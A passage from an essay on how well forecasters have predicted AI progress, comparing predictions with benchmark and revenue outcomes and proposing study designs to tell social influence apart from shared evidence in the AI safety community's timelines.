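| RE-Bench score (open-ended machine-learning problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
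| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters overestimated AI's ability on only one of the five tests, and underestimated revenue by almost half. They most overestimated public concern about AI. People who hear about AI risk every week may assume that everyone else does too, as the students in the experiments by Weaver and colleagues mistook a familiar opinion for a popular one. Some forecasters gave a different reason, saying they had expected AI to disrupt jobs.

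These results don't show that the community is right about AGI. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored slightly lower than those who expected it later, though the difference could be chance. Two forecasters can agree on next year's test scores but disagree by decades about AGI if one thinks the tests measure little of what matters. Epoch AI gives Lifland and Ege Erdil as an example.

Outsiders have often underestimated the speed of AI progress. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI reached the gold-medal standard in 2025. In the institute's later survey, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected AI to solve 33% of a set of hard programming problems by the end of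 2030. GPT-5.2 solved 33% of a recent set soon after the survey closed.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts over 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd wrote a well-known case for AGI by 2030 and chose which forecasts to score, so he had an interest in the result, but he listed his own misses. In early 2025, he couldn't tell whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. Such caution can make predicted dates move earlier over time even if forecasters don't copy one another.

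Bold public predictions have done worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counted one success among five settled predictions. The failures included forecasts that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021 and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the most prominent predictions, so its success rate is weak evidence about careful forecasters and better evidence about the claims people are most likely to hear repeated.

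AI researchers have both underestimated and overestimated the pace of progress. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares predictions from the AI Impacts surveys with what happened. Researchers expected AI to write simple sorting programs by 2026, and it did so in 2021. They expected robots to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, but robots could not do so by then. Because progress is so uneven, a forecaster's record on one kind of task is a poor guide to their accuracy on another, let alone on AGI.

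### Agreement, copying and truth

People can agree without copying one another and still be wrong. In the December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd gave only a 7% chance of this by the end of 2027, and very few people expected it much earlier. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems, and it seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems that September. Copying isn't needed to explain why a thousand researchers were so pessimistic, because they had all seen AI struggle with mathematics and drew the same mistaken conclusion.

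A belief can also spread entirely by repetition and still be true. One example is the prediction that, by Gaensbauer's account, more than a dozen people had taken from Hassabis. A listener who learns that a crowd relied on one forecaster should give up the extra confidence the crowd seemed to justify, but the forecaster's own evidence is no weaker.

An accurate forecast would not show that the community had reasoned well. If AGI arrives in 2027, people who copied an early date will have been right along with those who worked it out themselves.

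### Data that would separate the explanations

Researchers could ask people in advance how they would respond to a result. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute tried something similar in a pilot with eight experts and ten superforecasters, who forecast how AI would affect the pace of progress and society if certain hypothetical test results came true. When a real result arrives, researchers could compare each person's new forecast with the one they had said they would make:

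Unexplained change = actual change − change the person had predicted

Someone might give a median forecast of 2040 and say that a particular result would move it to 2036. If the result arrives and their median moves to 2032, the extra four years could come from other people's influence, but they could also come from other news, or from the result impressing them more than they expected. To separate these explanations, researchers would need a second group with similar knowledge who do not read the same forums or know the same people. If only the first group moved their forecasts by more than they had predicted, influence would be the most likely cause.

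A prominent essay with no new data would be another useful test. Researchers who already survey a panel every month could look for such an essay in a month without major AI results, and ask which members had read it. If readers moved their forecasts towards the date the essay predicts and other members didn't, the essay was probably responsible. Sending the essay to a random half of the panel would be a better test, since people who choose to read it may already have been changing their minds.

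The questions should cover obscure milestones as well as AGI, and everyone should see the same definitions each time. Forecasters should give an independent impression before seeing anyone else's number, and an all-things-considered view afterwards. If the independent impressions of people in AI safety changed in the same way as outsiders' after each major result, shared evidence would explain most of the change. If their independent impressions hardly changed while their all-things-considered views converged, the community's agreement would come more from its members' trust in one another.
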